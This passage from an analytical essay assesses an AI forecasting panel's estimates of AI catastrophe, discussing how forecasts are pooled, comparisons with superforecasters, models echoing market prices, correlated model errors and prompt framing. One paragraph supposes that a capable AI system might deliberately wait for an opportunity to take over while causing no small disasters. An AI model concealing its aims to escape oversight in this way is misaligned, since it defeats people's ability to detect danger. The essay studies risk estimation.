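For an AI catastrophe by 2050, the four models' estimates ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of about 6%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so those two must add up to about 12%. That makes the mean of all four about 5.3% and the geometric mean of odds about 4.5%. The pooling rule matters much less here than it did for the five invented people.

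A panel of four models can still give an unstable estimate. Harford, writing a couple of weeks after the launch, gives the 2050 figure as less than 5%, though his figure for a catastrophe from any cause is still 8.5%. If AIRO's estimate did fall, a drop of just over two percentage points in one of the middle two models' forecasts could have been enough to cause it.

On ordinary questions, the best AI forecasters are now about as good as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems matched superforecasters on the institute's test in July 2026. Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports that a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus finished the summer 0.26 points per question behind ten professional forecasters, a gap that could easily be due to chance.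 A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. Adding weaker bots made the team worse, and all 274 together finished 12 points behind.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result in *Not So Fast* because the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn. The Metaculus result doesn't have this weakness, since people and bots forecast the same questions that summer.

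A more serious objection for extinction is that AIRO's estimates may partly repeat the human estimates next to them in the table. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with those prices. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten the price, and that 442 had scored worse than it. Copying the price is sensible when the market is good, but there is no good market on extinction. A model that searches the web for one will find LEAP's results and Hinton's 10–20% instead.

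AIRO also includes conditional questions. When each model assumed that the best AI system six months later would score at the 75th percentile of the model's own forecast, its estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42, which would turn 0.47% into about 0.67%. Alexander reports that the AI systems the institute tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, and a new test was under way. Until its results are out, the 1.42 figure deserves less trust than the others.

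### From observable harms to unobservable ones

AIRO's most useful feature may be the range of severity it covers. Besides the death of a tenth of humanity, the models forecast the total harm from cyberattacks, misaligned AI and human-caused epidemics at several thresholds, including 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford sees an advantage in forecasting smaller losses because people can observe them and they may reveal something about larger ones.

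The thresholds form a ladder. If A is a small disaster, B a larger one and C a catastrophe, and each includes the one after it, then

P(C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if B)

We will be able to check the forecasts for A against events, and eventually perhaps those for B. The last factor remains a judgement, but a forecaster who has badly misjudged small disasters deserves somewhat less trust about large ones.

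How much forecasts of smaller disasters support a catastrophe estimate depends on how quickly the probability falls as disasters get bigger. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance by 2050 to an event with at least 50 deaths (or equivalent damage) and a 2% chance to one with about 800 million deaths. If the fall is steady, each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster about 1.6 times less likely. If each tenfold increase instead made a disaster three times less likely, the same 62% would lead to a catastrophe estimate of 0.023%, nearly 90 times lower than the experts' 2%. Researchers could eventually use records of small disasters to distinguish between these two rates, but only for disasters of that size.

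They couldn't show that the same rate holds for the largest disasters. Someone who expects a takeover to kill either almost nobody or almost everyone doesn't think of extinction as a larger version of a software failure. A capable system waiting for a good opportunity might cause no small disasters. On that view, ten years without disasters would be only weak evidence of safety, but they would reassure someone who mainly fears accidents and misuse.

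### Shared training and shared prompts

Four AI models provide less information than four independent forecasters because their errors are correlated. Spiro gave 568 resolved questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, without web search, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. By the formula for correlated errors, four models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, while four people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.5.

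The 0.77 figure probably overstates how much information the models share. Spiro measures error as the stated probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), so an event that nobody could have foreseen moves every forecaster's error in the same direction. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any information. AIRO's models are also newer and do their own research, which may make them differ more. But Spiro's three models came from three companies, while AIRO's launch models came from only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, because the rule against duplicates applies to model families, not companies.

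All three older models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If AIRO's models had even a small part of this bias on catastrophes, it would be larger than an estimate of 0.47%. Taking the median of four models wouldn't remove a bias they all shared.

People may also become less independent if they consult the same few models before answering. Spiro looked for this on Metaculus by following 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. Community forecasts moved slightly towards the forecasts the models later produced, but movement towards the truth explained the shift. The study would have detected an effect of the observed size only about 23% of the time, so it can't rule out such an effect.

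Prompts may also distort forecasts. *DeFrame* (2026), a study of social bias in language models, describes them as highly sensitive to whether a question is framed positively or negatively. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested models from several families, each answering separately, on a voting task about survival. It warns that its results depend on the particular wordings and that the size of the bias may differ in other contexts. Neither paper tested forecasts of catastrophe. If all four of AIRO's models receive the same prompt, any distortion it causes could affect them all.

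Such distortions are at least easy to measure in AI models. The survey of college graduates couldn't separate the effect of the unit from that of the examples, but AI models don't tire and, if each run starts afresh, don't remember their previous answers. The institute could test every combination of unit, examples and question order on all four models hundreds of times in a week, and publish the spread of answers next to the median.
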